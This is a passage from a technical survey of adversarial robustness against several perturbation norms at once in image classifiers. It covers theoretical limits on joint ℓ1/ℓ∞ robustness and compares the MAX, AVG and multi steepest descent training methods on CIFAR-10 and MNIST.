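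A drop of 23.5 points is almost certainly too small for the usual radii, since the ten models average 63.6% in ℓ∞ and would still have about 40% accuracy in the worst norm. In 2022, Croce and Hein tested one of the same models, the largest network from Gowal and co-authors, and its accuracy fell from 65.6% in ℓ∞ to 8.1% in ℓ1 at radius 12, a drop of 57.5 points. The mean drop over their five published ℓ∞-trained models was 51 points. The choice of attack may not be the main cause of the difference, because EAD was slightly stronger than SLIDE on Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, leaving 17.6% accuracy compared with 19.4%. Smaller ℓ1 radii, or an average over several radii, would explain the difference more easily.

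Talluri's preprint does support the earlier finding that ℓ∞-trained models are least robust to ℓ1 perturbations. They remain much more robust to ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues measured 71.1% ℓ2 accuracy for one such model, higher than for any ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested in 2022. Running ℓ1-AutoAttack on the same ten models at a stated radius, preferably 12, and counting the images that each model classifies correctly under attack in every norm would show how far current ℓ∞-trained models fall in ℓ1.

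## When no classifier can resist both norms

The accuracies in the previous section come from particular networks, and better training might raise them. On some artificial tasks, however, a limit applies to every possible classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

### The dual norm and linear classifiers

The calculation of the hull radius showed that an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by the radius times the dual norm of the weights w. Hölder's inequality extends this from ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ to every pair of dual norms, for any perturbation δ:

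$$|w\cdot\delta| \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

If a linear classifier with weights w puts an input's score on the correct side of zero by a margin m, the input stays correctly classified under every ℓp attack smaller than m/‖w‖_q. For every w, some perturbation δ of exactly that size brings the score to zero.

Here are two weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, and the size of attack each can withstand on an input with margin 1.

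| Weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The two weight vectors are equally robust in ℓ2, but the sparse one is twice as robust in ℓ∞ and the even one is twice as robust in ℓ1. This factor of two is the square root of the number of inputs. With 10,000 equal weights of 0.01, an ℓ∞ attacker needs a perturbation of size 0.01, while an ℓ1 attacker needs one of size 100. Robustness to ℓ∞ therefore favours a few large weights, and robustness to ℓ1 favours many small ones. Tramèr and Boneh credit Demontis and co-authors with showing this trade-off between dual norms in linear classifiers.

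A non-linear classifier might avoid this trade-off by detecting which attack it faces and then relying on the features that attack can't change. Ruling this out requires a task in which the two attacks can't be distinguished from the perturbed inputs.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh took such a task from Tsipras and co-authors, who had used it to study the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

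- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d is a normal random number with mean yη and standard deviation 1.

The lean η is α/√d for some constant α, so it shrinks as the number of weak features grows. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of the weak features can predict it very reliably.

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if every classifier has an average error of at least 1/C over the two, where C is the number of classes. This threshold equals the error of random guessing when there are two classes but is only 10% when there are ten, so the definition makes sense mainly for two. Their Theorem 1 states that ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2η and ℓ1 perturbations of size 2 are mutually exclusive for this task, so every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2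 and a union accuracy of at most 50%.

The proof needs only one fixed perturbation in each norm:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. Their mean moves from yη to −yη, which is what the opposite label would produce. The strong feature stays as it was.
2. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, which uses the whole budget of 2. The weak features stay as they were.

This gives four groups of attacked inputs.

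| True label | Attack | x₀ usually equals | Mean of the weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −η |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −η |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +η |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +η |

The top two rows have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, and so do the bottom two. Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on inputs like those in the top two rows, and b the same probability for the bottom two. Then

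$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b), \qquad \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 = \tfrac12(1-a) + \tfrac12 b$$

and the two accuracies add up to 1. Every gain against one attack is an equal loss against the other. A cleverer attacker could only lower the total.

The proof does not use p₀. Even if the strong feature always matched the label, so that using it alone gave 100% clean accuracy, the limit would still be 50%.

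### The theorem in numbers

Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02 and a strong feature that is correct 95% of the time. The attackers then have radii of 0.04 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1.

For label +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is correct with probability 97.7%. The ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2, which reduces accuracy to 97.6%. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower all 10,000 features by 0.04, which moves the mean to −200 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ keeps its 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, because a change of 0.04 cannot flip that sign. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse x₀ whenever it is correct, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

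| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ (0.04) | ℓ1 (2) | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Sign of x₀ | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Best clean classifier, 2.94·x₀ + 0.04·(sum) | 99.2% | 9.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% |
| Always +1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier that ignores its input does best on average, and also on the union. The sign of x₀ falls short of 50% because a sensible attacker leaves x₀ alone when it is already wrong. The attack in the proof reverses x₀ even then, which would give the classifier 5% accuracy.

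The radius an ℓ∞ attacker needs to reverse the weak features shrinks as their number grows. With a million of them and the same α, a radius of 0.004 is enough. In the 10,000-feature task, an ℓ1 attacker would need a budget of 400 to reverse the weak features instead of x₀, which is 200 times the budget allowed.

### Other pairs of perturbations

Reversing x₀ takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. Reversing all the weak features takes 2η·d^(1/r) in the ℓr norm, which depends heavily on r:

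| Norm | ℓ1 | ℓ4/3 | ℓ2 | ℓ4 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size needed to reverse 10,000 weak features | 400 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Since η is α/√d, the size grows with d for norms below ℓ2, shrinks for norms above it and stays constant at 2α for ℓ2 itself. Tramèr and Boneh therefore extend the theorem to any dual pair ℓp and ℓq with p < 2. For instance, ℓ4 perturbations of size 0.4 and ℓ4/3 perturbations of size 2 are mutually exclusive here. (Their paper misprints the exponent. The ℓq size of the reversal is of order d^(1/q − 1/2).)

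The proof needs only one attacker who can reverse x₀ and another who can reverse the weak features, so the two norms don't have to be dual. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can reverse x₀. Suppose η is 0.04 instead of 0.02. The sum of the weak features then keeps 97.7% accuracy under that ℓ2 attack, and the strong feature keeps its 95% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.08, so each attack alone is easy to resist. But no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two. ℓ2 robustness can therefore conflict with ℓ∞ robustness as well, even though ℓ2 usually falls between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in experiments.

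Tramèr and Boneh also prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the spatial attacker move x₀, which is normally distributed with mean y, to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak features. The attacked inputs with opposite labels are then nearly identical, and any classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 49. For α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can keep the error against each attack below 10%, but a numerical estimate puts the lowest average error of any single classifier at about 42.5%.

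### Where joint robustness becomes possible

The theorem requires each attack to be strong enough to completely reverse its group of features. If either is weaker than that, the limit can disappear. Here are four settings for the task with 10,000 weak features, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 95%.

| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ1 radius | Classifier | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.9 | Sign of x₀ | 95.0% |
| 0.04 | 1.9 | Sign of x₀ if x₀ is within 0.04 of ±1, otherwise sign of the weak sum | 92.7% |
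| 0.005 | 2 | Sign of the weak sum | 93.3% |
| 0.04 | 2 | Any | at most 50% |

In the first setting, the ℓ1 attacker can't change the sign of x₀, and in the third, the ℓ∞ attacker can't cancel enough of the lean in the weak features. In the second, an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1.9 can change the sign of x₀ but can't bring it within 0.04 of the opposite value. A value such as −0.9 therefore reveals the attack, and the classifier switches to the weak features, which the ℓ1 attacker can barely change. Raising the budget from 1.9 to 2 removes this sign of an attack and reduces the best possible union accuracy from at least 92.7% to 50%.

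The drop is this sharp because the feature x₀ takes only two values. If x₀ were noisy, the classifier couldn't be sure that a value of −0.9 meant an attack, and accuracy would probably fall gradually.

The task in which Tramèr and Boneh showed the power of mixed attacks is this one at other settings. The radii are 3/√d for ℓ∞ (three quarters of what a full reversal takes) and 3 for ℓ1. The non-linear classifier that resists both norms there takes the sign of

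$$3\cdot\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i$$

For label +1, the second term has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The ℓ∞ attacker lowers it by 6. The ℓ1 attacker changes sign(x₀) from +1 to −1, which also lowers the score by 6, and the rest of the budget has almost no effect. If the classifier used 3·x₀ instead of 3·sign(x₀), an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 3 could lower the score by 9. With 10,000 weak features, the union accuracy is about 67%. No linear classifier exceeds 50%, because an attacker who mixes the two norms in this task can erase all information about the label, and against a linear classifier, mixing has no advantage over using one norm.

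(Tramèr and Boneh give the union accuracy as at least 65% from 200 weak features upwards. Their calculation has the attacker spend 2 on x₀, although slightly more than 1 is enough to change its sign. With the rest spent on weak features, the accuracy at 200 features is about 63%, and 65% holds from roughly 750 upwards. The conclusion is the same.)

### Two concentric spheres

An earlier argument that the conflict is unavoidable uses geometry. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduced a task whose two classes are spheres, one inside the other. It proved that if a model misclassifies even a small constant fraction of the points, typical points lie within a distance of order 1/√n of an error, where n is the dimension. This limits robustness in a single norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) used the same spheres in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* to compare ℓ2 with ℓ∞.

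They define the decision axis for a norm as the set of points whose nearest neighbours in two different classes are equally far away in that norm. It is the natural boundary for a classifier that wants the largest margin. For spheres of radius r₁ < r₂, the ℓ2 decision axis is a sphere halfway between them. The ℓ∞ axis has a different shape. To find one of its points, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put a cube on the "north pole" of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. If the cube has side 2Δ, the corner (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ) has length r₂, so

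$$\Delta = \frac{-2r_1 + \sqrt{r_1^2 + 3r_2^2 + n\,(r_2^2 - r_1^2)}}{n+3}$$

The centre of the cube lies on the ℓ∞ axis, directly above the pole at a distance Δ that shrinks like 1/√n. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions, Δ is 0.014, whereas the ℓ2 axis is 0.15 from every point on the spheres. An ℓ2 attacker who starts at the pole therefore needs only about a tenth as large a perturbation against a classifier that has learned the ℓ∞ axis as against one that has learned the ℓ2 axis. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks with a certified ℓ∞ defence on the spheres, and the networks became less robust in ℓ2 as the dimension rose.

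Their example doesn't support their conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, because the halfway sphere is as good as possible in both norms. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√n, so it can't cross a boundary 0.15 away unless ε is at least 0.15/√n, or 0.0027. No classifier can guarantee more than that at every point, because the two spheres are only 0.3/√n apart in ℓ∞ along the diagonal. The ℓ∞ axis has a larger ℓ∞ margin near the poles, but the same worst-case margin.

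Points near the poles are also rare. In a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ∞ axis lies about 0.144 from the inner sphere, almost as far as the ℓ2 axis. This contradicts Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's statement that most of the ℓ∞ axis approaches the inner sphere as the dimension grows. Their theorem assumes the attacker can start from any point on the sphere, however unlikely. It shows that aiming for the best ℓ∞ boundary can reduce ℓ2 robustness, but a classifier on this task can avoid this loss.

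Their interpretation of the MNIST results is more convincing. Like Tramèr and Boneh, they reject the claim by Schott and co-authors that Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network overfits. They add that Schott's own models are also much less robust to one norm than to the other. One had 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 8% under ℓ∞ attacks, and another had 77% under ℓ∞ and 39% under ℓ2.

### Bounds in later papers

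Later theory mostly concerns how to train a multi-norm model, and none of the following results proves that a conflict is unavoidable.

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeats the volume argument of Araujo and colleagues and adds that it extends to other pairs of norms. Even if two balls barely overlap, a classifier could still be correct on both.

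Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, which presents the CURE training methods, split the union error over two norms into two parts. Let ℓr be the norm in which the model has the higher error and ℓq the other. Then

$$\text{union error} = \text{error under } \ell_r + \text{share of inputs that survive } \ell_r \text{ but not } \ell_q$$

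They call the last term the alignment error. In the ten-image example near the start, the model failed on 50% of images under ℓ∞ and on another 20% (images 7 and 9) only under ℓ1, so the union error over the two norms was 70%. The equation holds for any model and any data, so it can describe a conflict between the norms but can't explain why it occurs.

Jiang and colleagues also bound the union error from above. For two classes, and under an assumption from earlier work on clean and robust accuracy, they state that a model's union error exceeds the lowest possible ℓr error by at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how far the model's training loss is from its minimum. The second is small when the model's guaranteed margins in the two norms agree for the inputs it already classifies correctly under ℓr.

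The first term is a problem because the theorem defines the loss on unperturbed inputs. The best clean classifier in the table of worked figures has the lowest possible clean loss, which makes this term zero, yet it fails on 90.7% of inputs under ℓ∞. The other term covers only the 9.3% of inputs that survive the attack, so it can't account for those failures. For the bound to hold, the loss would have to be measured on attacked inputs. The practical idea of bringing the margins in the two norms closer together doesn't depend on the bound, so its support has to come from the experiments.

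The theorems in *RAMP* instead concern a training step that adds part of the update from clean images to the update from adversarial ones. By the main theorem's estimate, this mixture is usually closer than the ordinary adversarial update to the ideal adversarial update, the one that unlimited data would give. The theorem assumes independent samples and a number of model parameters that tends to infinity. In measurements on a ResNet-18, the mixture's advantage in squared error was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ after 5 epochs and 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ after 60.

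A companion theorem on convergence also assumes that, for the current weights, the newest adversarial examples have no higher loss than those from the previous step. An exact attack would do the opposite, since it finds the examples with the highest loss for those weights. Neither theorem distinguishes one norm from several, so neither bounds the union error.

### From artificial tasks to images

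Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so their theorem does not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current models learn superficial statistics that behave like the features in their distribution. If so, the theorem would apply to current networks, but a network that learned better features could avoid the trade-off.

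One might look for an unavoidable conflict directly in the data. Suppose two images x and x′ have different labels, and some third image lies within the ℓ∞ radius of x and within the ℓ1 radius of x′. Any classifier must then fail on one of them. Such an image exists exactly when

$$\sum_i \max\big(|x_i - x'_i| - \epsilon_\infty,\ 0\big) \;\le\; \epsilon_1$$

On CIFAR-10, at the usual radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, no classifier could resist both norms if two images with different labels were nearly identical. If two images differ by only 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values, the largest allowed ℓ∞ perturbation of one still leaves it an ℓ1 distance of 211 from the other, well beyond the radius of 12. Photographs of different objects normally differ by far more than 0.1 per value.

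However, the absence of such pairs proves little. In Tramèr and Boneh's task with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs with opposite labels leave a total of about 10,900 against a budget of 2, so a search for colliding pairs would find nothing. The limit in that task comes from the overlap of whole distributions, which is much harder to test on images. Human vision may be better evidence. People recognise a photograph after four of its pixels turn white or every value shifts by 8/255. This suggests that images contain features robust to both changes, though nobody has run a worst-case attack on a person.

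Training can also fail when a robust classifier exists. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for ℓ2 with two parallel flat classes of dimension k. They compare a nearest-neighbour classifier with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only in balls around the training points. This training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or about 1,000 times as many when k is 20. Real networks don't behave arbitrarily outside those balls, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

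More data and larger models can help to separate the two explanations, because they can't move a limit that holds for every classifier. The 2024 *RAMP* results on CIFAR-10, at the usual radii, show substantial movement:

| Network | Extra training data | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | no | 44.6% |
| WideResNet-34-20, fine-tuned | no | 46.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned | yes | 52.9% |
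| WideResNet-70-16, fine-tuned | yes | 53.3% |

Any unavoidable limit on CIFAR-10 therefore lies above 53.3%, and most of the gain came with extra data. This gain doesn't necessarily mean that the conflict got smaller, because robustness in each single norm also rises with data. The largest network had about 65.6% accuracy in ℓ∞ before fine-tuning, 12 points more than its final union accuracy, while the gap for the ResNet-18 was only about 4 points. The larger gap could mean that there is a real conflict between the norms in better models, or only that a short fine-tuning run achieves less than full training would.

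With the ℓ∞ radius fixed at 8/255, *RAMP* trained ResNet-18 models from scratch at ℓ1 radii of 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Union accuracy was 46.0%, 45.9%, 44.0%, 43.3% and 41.9%. Tripling the ℓ1 radius lowered accuracy by about 4 points, far less than the collapse in the artificial task. This is probably because natural images have many features of intermediate strength, and an attacker can destroy only a few at a time.

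A cleaner test would train single-norm and multi-norm models with the same architecture, data and number of updates, and repeat this at several dataset sizes. If the gap between them closed as the data grew, the conflict would be a failure of training. If the gap stayed the same, that would be the best available evidence that part of the loss is unavoidable, though a weakness shared by all the training methods could also explain it.

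## Training on all norms at once: worst-case, averaged and steepest-descent methods

Adversarial training against one norm produces one perturbed copy of each training image. Attacking the image separately in each of the three norms produces three copies, and Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019 to train on either the copy with the highest loss (MAX) or all three (AVG). Maini and colleagues then proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which uses all three norms to build a single perturbation.

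### What MAX and AVG minimise

MAX and AVG start in the same way, with a separate PGD attack on the image in each norm. MAX then compares the losses of the resulting perturbations and updates the weights on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{p} \; \max_{\delta \in B_p} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

Here B_p is the ℓp ball and i runs over the training images. AVG updates the weights on every perturbation, with equal weight for each of the n norms:

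$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \frac1n \sum_{p} \; \max_{\delta \in B_p} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

MAX therefore aims at union accuracy and AVG at average accuracy, and the two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on an image under each of the three attacks, and another has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 2. The second model is better under AVG because its average loss is lower (0.8 against 1), but worse under MAX because its maximum loss is higher (2 against 1). An attacker who can choose any of the three norms would use the third, where the second model is very weak.

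MAX and AVG both need a full attack in every norm, so the attack computation grows in proportion to the number of norms. With three norms and ten steps per attack, each image takes 30 gradient computations instead of 10. MAX trains on only one of the three perturbations, but it has to compute all three to compare them. AVG also needs more memory, since each batch contains several copies of every image. Tramèr and Boneh had to halve their batch size on CIFAR-10 to fit AVG on the graphics card, and they doubled the number of training steps to compensate.

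### Multi steepest descent

MSD has the same objective as MAX. If every attack found the true maximum in its ball, MAX would already train on the worst perturbation in the union, as Maini and colleagues point out. Real attacks fall short of this, and MSD is an attempt to get closer to the true maximum by letting the norms share their progress:

1. Start from a perturbation δ of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
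3. For each norm, take that norm's steepest-descent step from δ and project the result onto that norm's ball. This gives one candidate per norm.
4. Compute the loss of each candidate and keep the candidate with the highest loss as the new δ.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations, then train on the final δ.

In symbols, with v_p for the step and P_p for the projection, each iteration is

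$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(\theta, x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}, y\big)$$

A projection onto one of the balls produces the final perturbation, so MSD doesn't train on mixtures that fall outside their union. For ℓ1, Maini and colleagues spread each step over the k values with the largest gradients instead of changing only one value. They drew k at random between 5 and 20 at each iteration.

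MSD takes less compute than MAX because its three candidates share one gradient. Each MSD iteration uses one backward pass for the gradient and three forward passes for the losses, while the three separate PGD steps in MAX use three of each. If the two kinds of pass take about the same time, an iteration takes four units of time for MSD, six for MAX and two for single-norm training. Croce and Hein timed the methods in 2022 and found nearly these ratios. MSD took about twice as long per epoch as single-norm training, and MAX and AVG took slightly more than three times as long.

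### Two iterations by hand

The following invented example has two inputs and, to keep it short, only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Let a and b be the changes to the two inputs, and let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = 3a + 2b + 20b^2$$

The radii are 0.2 for ℓ∞ and 0.3 for ℓ1, so neither ball contains the other. The ℓ∞ step changes each input by 0.1, and the ℓ1 step changes the input with the larger gradient by 0.2.

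| Iteration | Gradient | ℓ∞ candidate | Its loss | ℓ1 candidate | Its loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | (0.2, 0) | 0.6 | ℓ∞ |
| 2 | (3, 6) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.8 | (0.05, 0.25) | 1.9 | ℓ1 |

In the second iteration, the ℓ1 step moves (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3). This has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4, so the projection subtracts 0.05 from each entry. A third iteration reaches (0, 0.3), with a loss of 2.4, the highest in either ball.

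The separate attacks never reach that point. The ℓ1 attack goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0.3, 0), where the loss is 0.9. It changes only a, because the gradient for b stays at 2 as long as b is zero. The ℓ∞ attack ends at (0.2, 0.2) with a loss of 1.8, so MAX would train on the ℓ∞ point. If the model misclassifies this input whenever its loss exceeds 2, MAX would treat the input as safe.

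MSD finds the better point, (0, 0.3), because the ℓ∞ step changes b a little, which exposes the steep rise in loss along b. The ℓ1 step can then follow that rise. The point lies in the ℓ1 ball, so a better ℓ1 attack would have found it too. Starting the attack from a random point with b above 0.025 would be enough.

Switching is harder on real images than in the example. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used an ℓ∞ step of 0.003, which changes all 3,072 values and has an ℓ1 norm of 9.2. After two steps, the perturbation is outside the ℓ1 ball of radius 12. Once every value has changed by the full 0.03, the ℓ1 norm is 92, and projecting back onto the ℓ1 ball removes nearly 90% of each change. The ℓ1 candidate would then probably have a much lower loss than the ℓ∞ one, so most switches from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 likely happen in the first few iterations.

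### The 2019 results

Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and a small convolutional network on MNIST against all three norms. The first row of each table gives the no-trade-off benchmark.

| CIFAR-10 (ε∞ = 4/255, ε1 = 2000/255) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | – | 71.0% | 66.2% | 68.6% (at best) | 66.2% (at best) |
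| MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 59.4% |

| MNIST (ε∞ = 0.3, ε2 = 2, ε1 = 10) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | – | 91.1% | 71.8% | 78.5% | 80.5% (at best) | 71.8% (at best) |
| MAX | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 52.4% |
| AVG | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 63.0% | 49.9% |

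On both datasets, MAX and AVG had much higher union accuracy than the best single-norm models, which reached 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on MNIST. Both still fell short of the union accuracy benchmark, by 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 points on MNIST, where gradient masking made the training attacks unreliable.

The difference between MAX and AVG in union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is small, at 17 of the 1,000 test images. AVG also did not beat MAX on average accuracy, which it is designed to improve.

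On CIFAR-10, each model's union accuracy was only about three points below its average accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh infer that most images are robust to both kinds of perturbation or to neither, and that some images are easier to classify robustly than others. This explanation fits MNIST less well, since the two measures were 11 to 13 points apart there.

### Perfect accuracy on the training images

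The MAX and AVG models on CIFAR-10 had 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training against several norms widens the adversarial generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. For the MAX model, the gap in union accuracy would be about 39 points. They suggest that the networks may be memorising more details of individual training images because they cannot find features that are robust to both attacks.

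If this is right, the networks were large enough, and the optimiser good enough, to resist both training attacks on every training image, but this robustness did not carry over to new images. More training data would then be a more promising remedy than a better optimiser, which is consistent with the higher union accuracies that *RAMP* obtained in 2024 with extra data.

Perfect training accuracy doesn't show that the conflict between norms is avoidable. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, no classifier can exceed 50% union accuracy on new inputs, but the training inputs are so far apart that a large enough network could memorise the right answer around each of them. The training accuracy also depends on the attacks used in training, which had only 10 steps for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ1, so a stronger attack might have found errors on the training images.

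Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that adversarial training can miss a solution that exists. They trained an AVG model on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, and it reached 73.0% average accuracy. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple rule could send images with such pixels to a model trained on rotations and all others to a model trained on ℓ∞ noise. By Tramèr and Boneh's reasoning, this rule would reach the benchmark of (71.0 + 82.5)/2, or about 76.8%, which is higher than the AVG model's accuracy. The rule may not improve union accuracy, and a similar one isn't available for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations because they leave no such obvious mark.

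### The 2020 results

Maini and colleagues compared MAX, AVG and MSD against all three norms on MNIST, using the same small architecture as Tramèr and Boneh, and on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. Each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 test images after a wide set of attacks, most of them with ten random restarts.

| MNIST (ε∞ = 0.3, ε2 = 2, ε1 = 10) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
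| Separate models | – | 90.3% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 69.2% (at best) |
| MAX | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| AVG | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

| CIFAR-10 (ε∞ = 0.03, ε2 = 0.5, ε1 = 12) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | – | 50.7% | 61.6% | 7.9% | – |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
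| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD had the highest union accuracy on both datasets, by 16.3 points on MNIST and 6.4 on CIFAR-10. AVG had higher ℓ∞ accuracy than MSD on MNIST and higher ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on each dataset it was weak in another norm. The CIFAR-10 table has no benchmark for union accuracy because training against ℓ1 alone had failed.

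MAX was 7.2 points ahead of AVG on MNIST but 5.7 points behind it on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is odd because MAX's objective is robustness to the union of the perturbation types. Maini and colleagues attribute the reversal to training that settles in poor local optima, which differ between the datasets.

The CIFAR-10 result may also have a simpler cause, a weak ℓ1 attack. MAX trains on an ℓ1 perturbation only when the ℓ1 attack finds a higher loss than the other two. A weak attack will rarely do that, so the model trains on few ℓ1 perturbations and ends up with low ℓ1 accuracy (39.4%). AVG trains on the ℓ1 perturbation of every image, however weak the attack. If this explanation is correct, a stronger ℓ1 attack should help MAX more than AVG. Croce and Hein retrained both with a stronger ℓ1 attack in 2022, and MAX did better than AVG on CIFAR-10.

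On MNIST, AVG was weak because of gradient masking. The AVG network kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 45.4% under the pointwise attack, while the MSD network kept 70.4% and 70.7%.

### Sensitivity to training settings

The MAX and AVG rows above come from models that Maini and colleagues had to adjust by hand:

- For MNIST, they enlarged the ℓ1 radius in training from 10 to 12. They also stopped MAX after the fourth epoch, because further training pushed the model towards ℓ∞ robustness, and gave its ℓ1 attack more steps and restarts.
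- For CIFAR-10, they reduced the ℓ2 radius in training from 0.5 to 0.3 for both methods, and stopped MAX at epoch 45 of 50.

MSD trained at the radii on which they tested it, and it needed no early stopping.

Their search over training settings on MNIST covered 24 combinations of step sizes, with four values for ℓ1, two for ℓ2 and three for ℓ∞. Only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, and AVG was even less reliable. Around 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. By these figures MSD is much easier to tune than the other two, although more than half of its settings still gave a poor model.

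Early stopping helps on MNIST because gradient masking makes the loss misleading. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Minimising the loss more thoroughly is therefore more likely to produce masking, whichever of the three methods is used. Tramèr and Boneh used a third of each radius in the first epoch of MNIST training to speed up convergence. Maini and colleagues think this may also have changed the balance between the attacks.

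Adjusting the step sizes in MSD can correct an imbalance between the norms. MSD compares the candidates after a single step, so lengthening one norm's step makes its candidate more likely to have the highest loss. Maini and colleagues report that changing the relative step sizes reduced the number of threshold filters in MSD networks and improved accuracy against the pointwise attack. The same change had almost no effect on MAX and AVG networks. This is expected, because each separate attack runs for 50 to 100 steps and reaches a similar loss with any reasonable step size. Maini and colleagues also caution that the number of threshold filters doesn't reliably predict robustness.

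### Why the 2019 and 2020 figures differ

MAX reaches 61.1% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper but 34.9% in Maini and colleagues' paper. Most of this difference probably comes from the setting, since Maini and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius almost twice as large, an ℓ1 radius about one and a half times as large, an additional norm and a network with a quarter of the parameters. When they used Tramèr and Boneh's network size and radii, MSD reached 63.2% union accuracy, compared with 61.1% for MAX.

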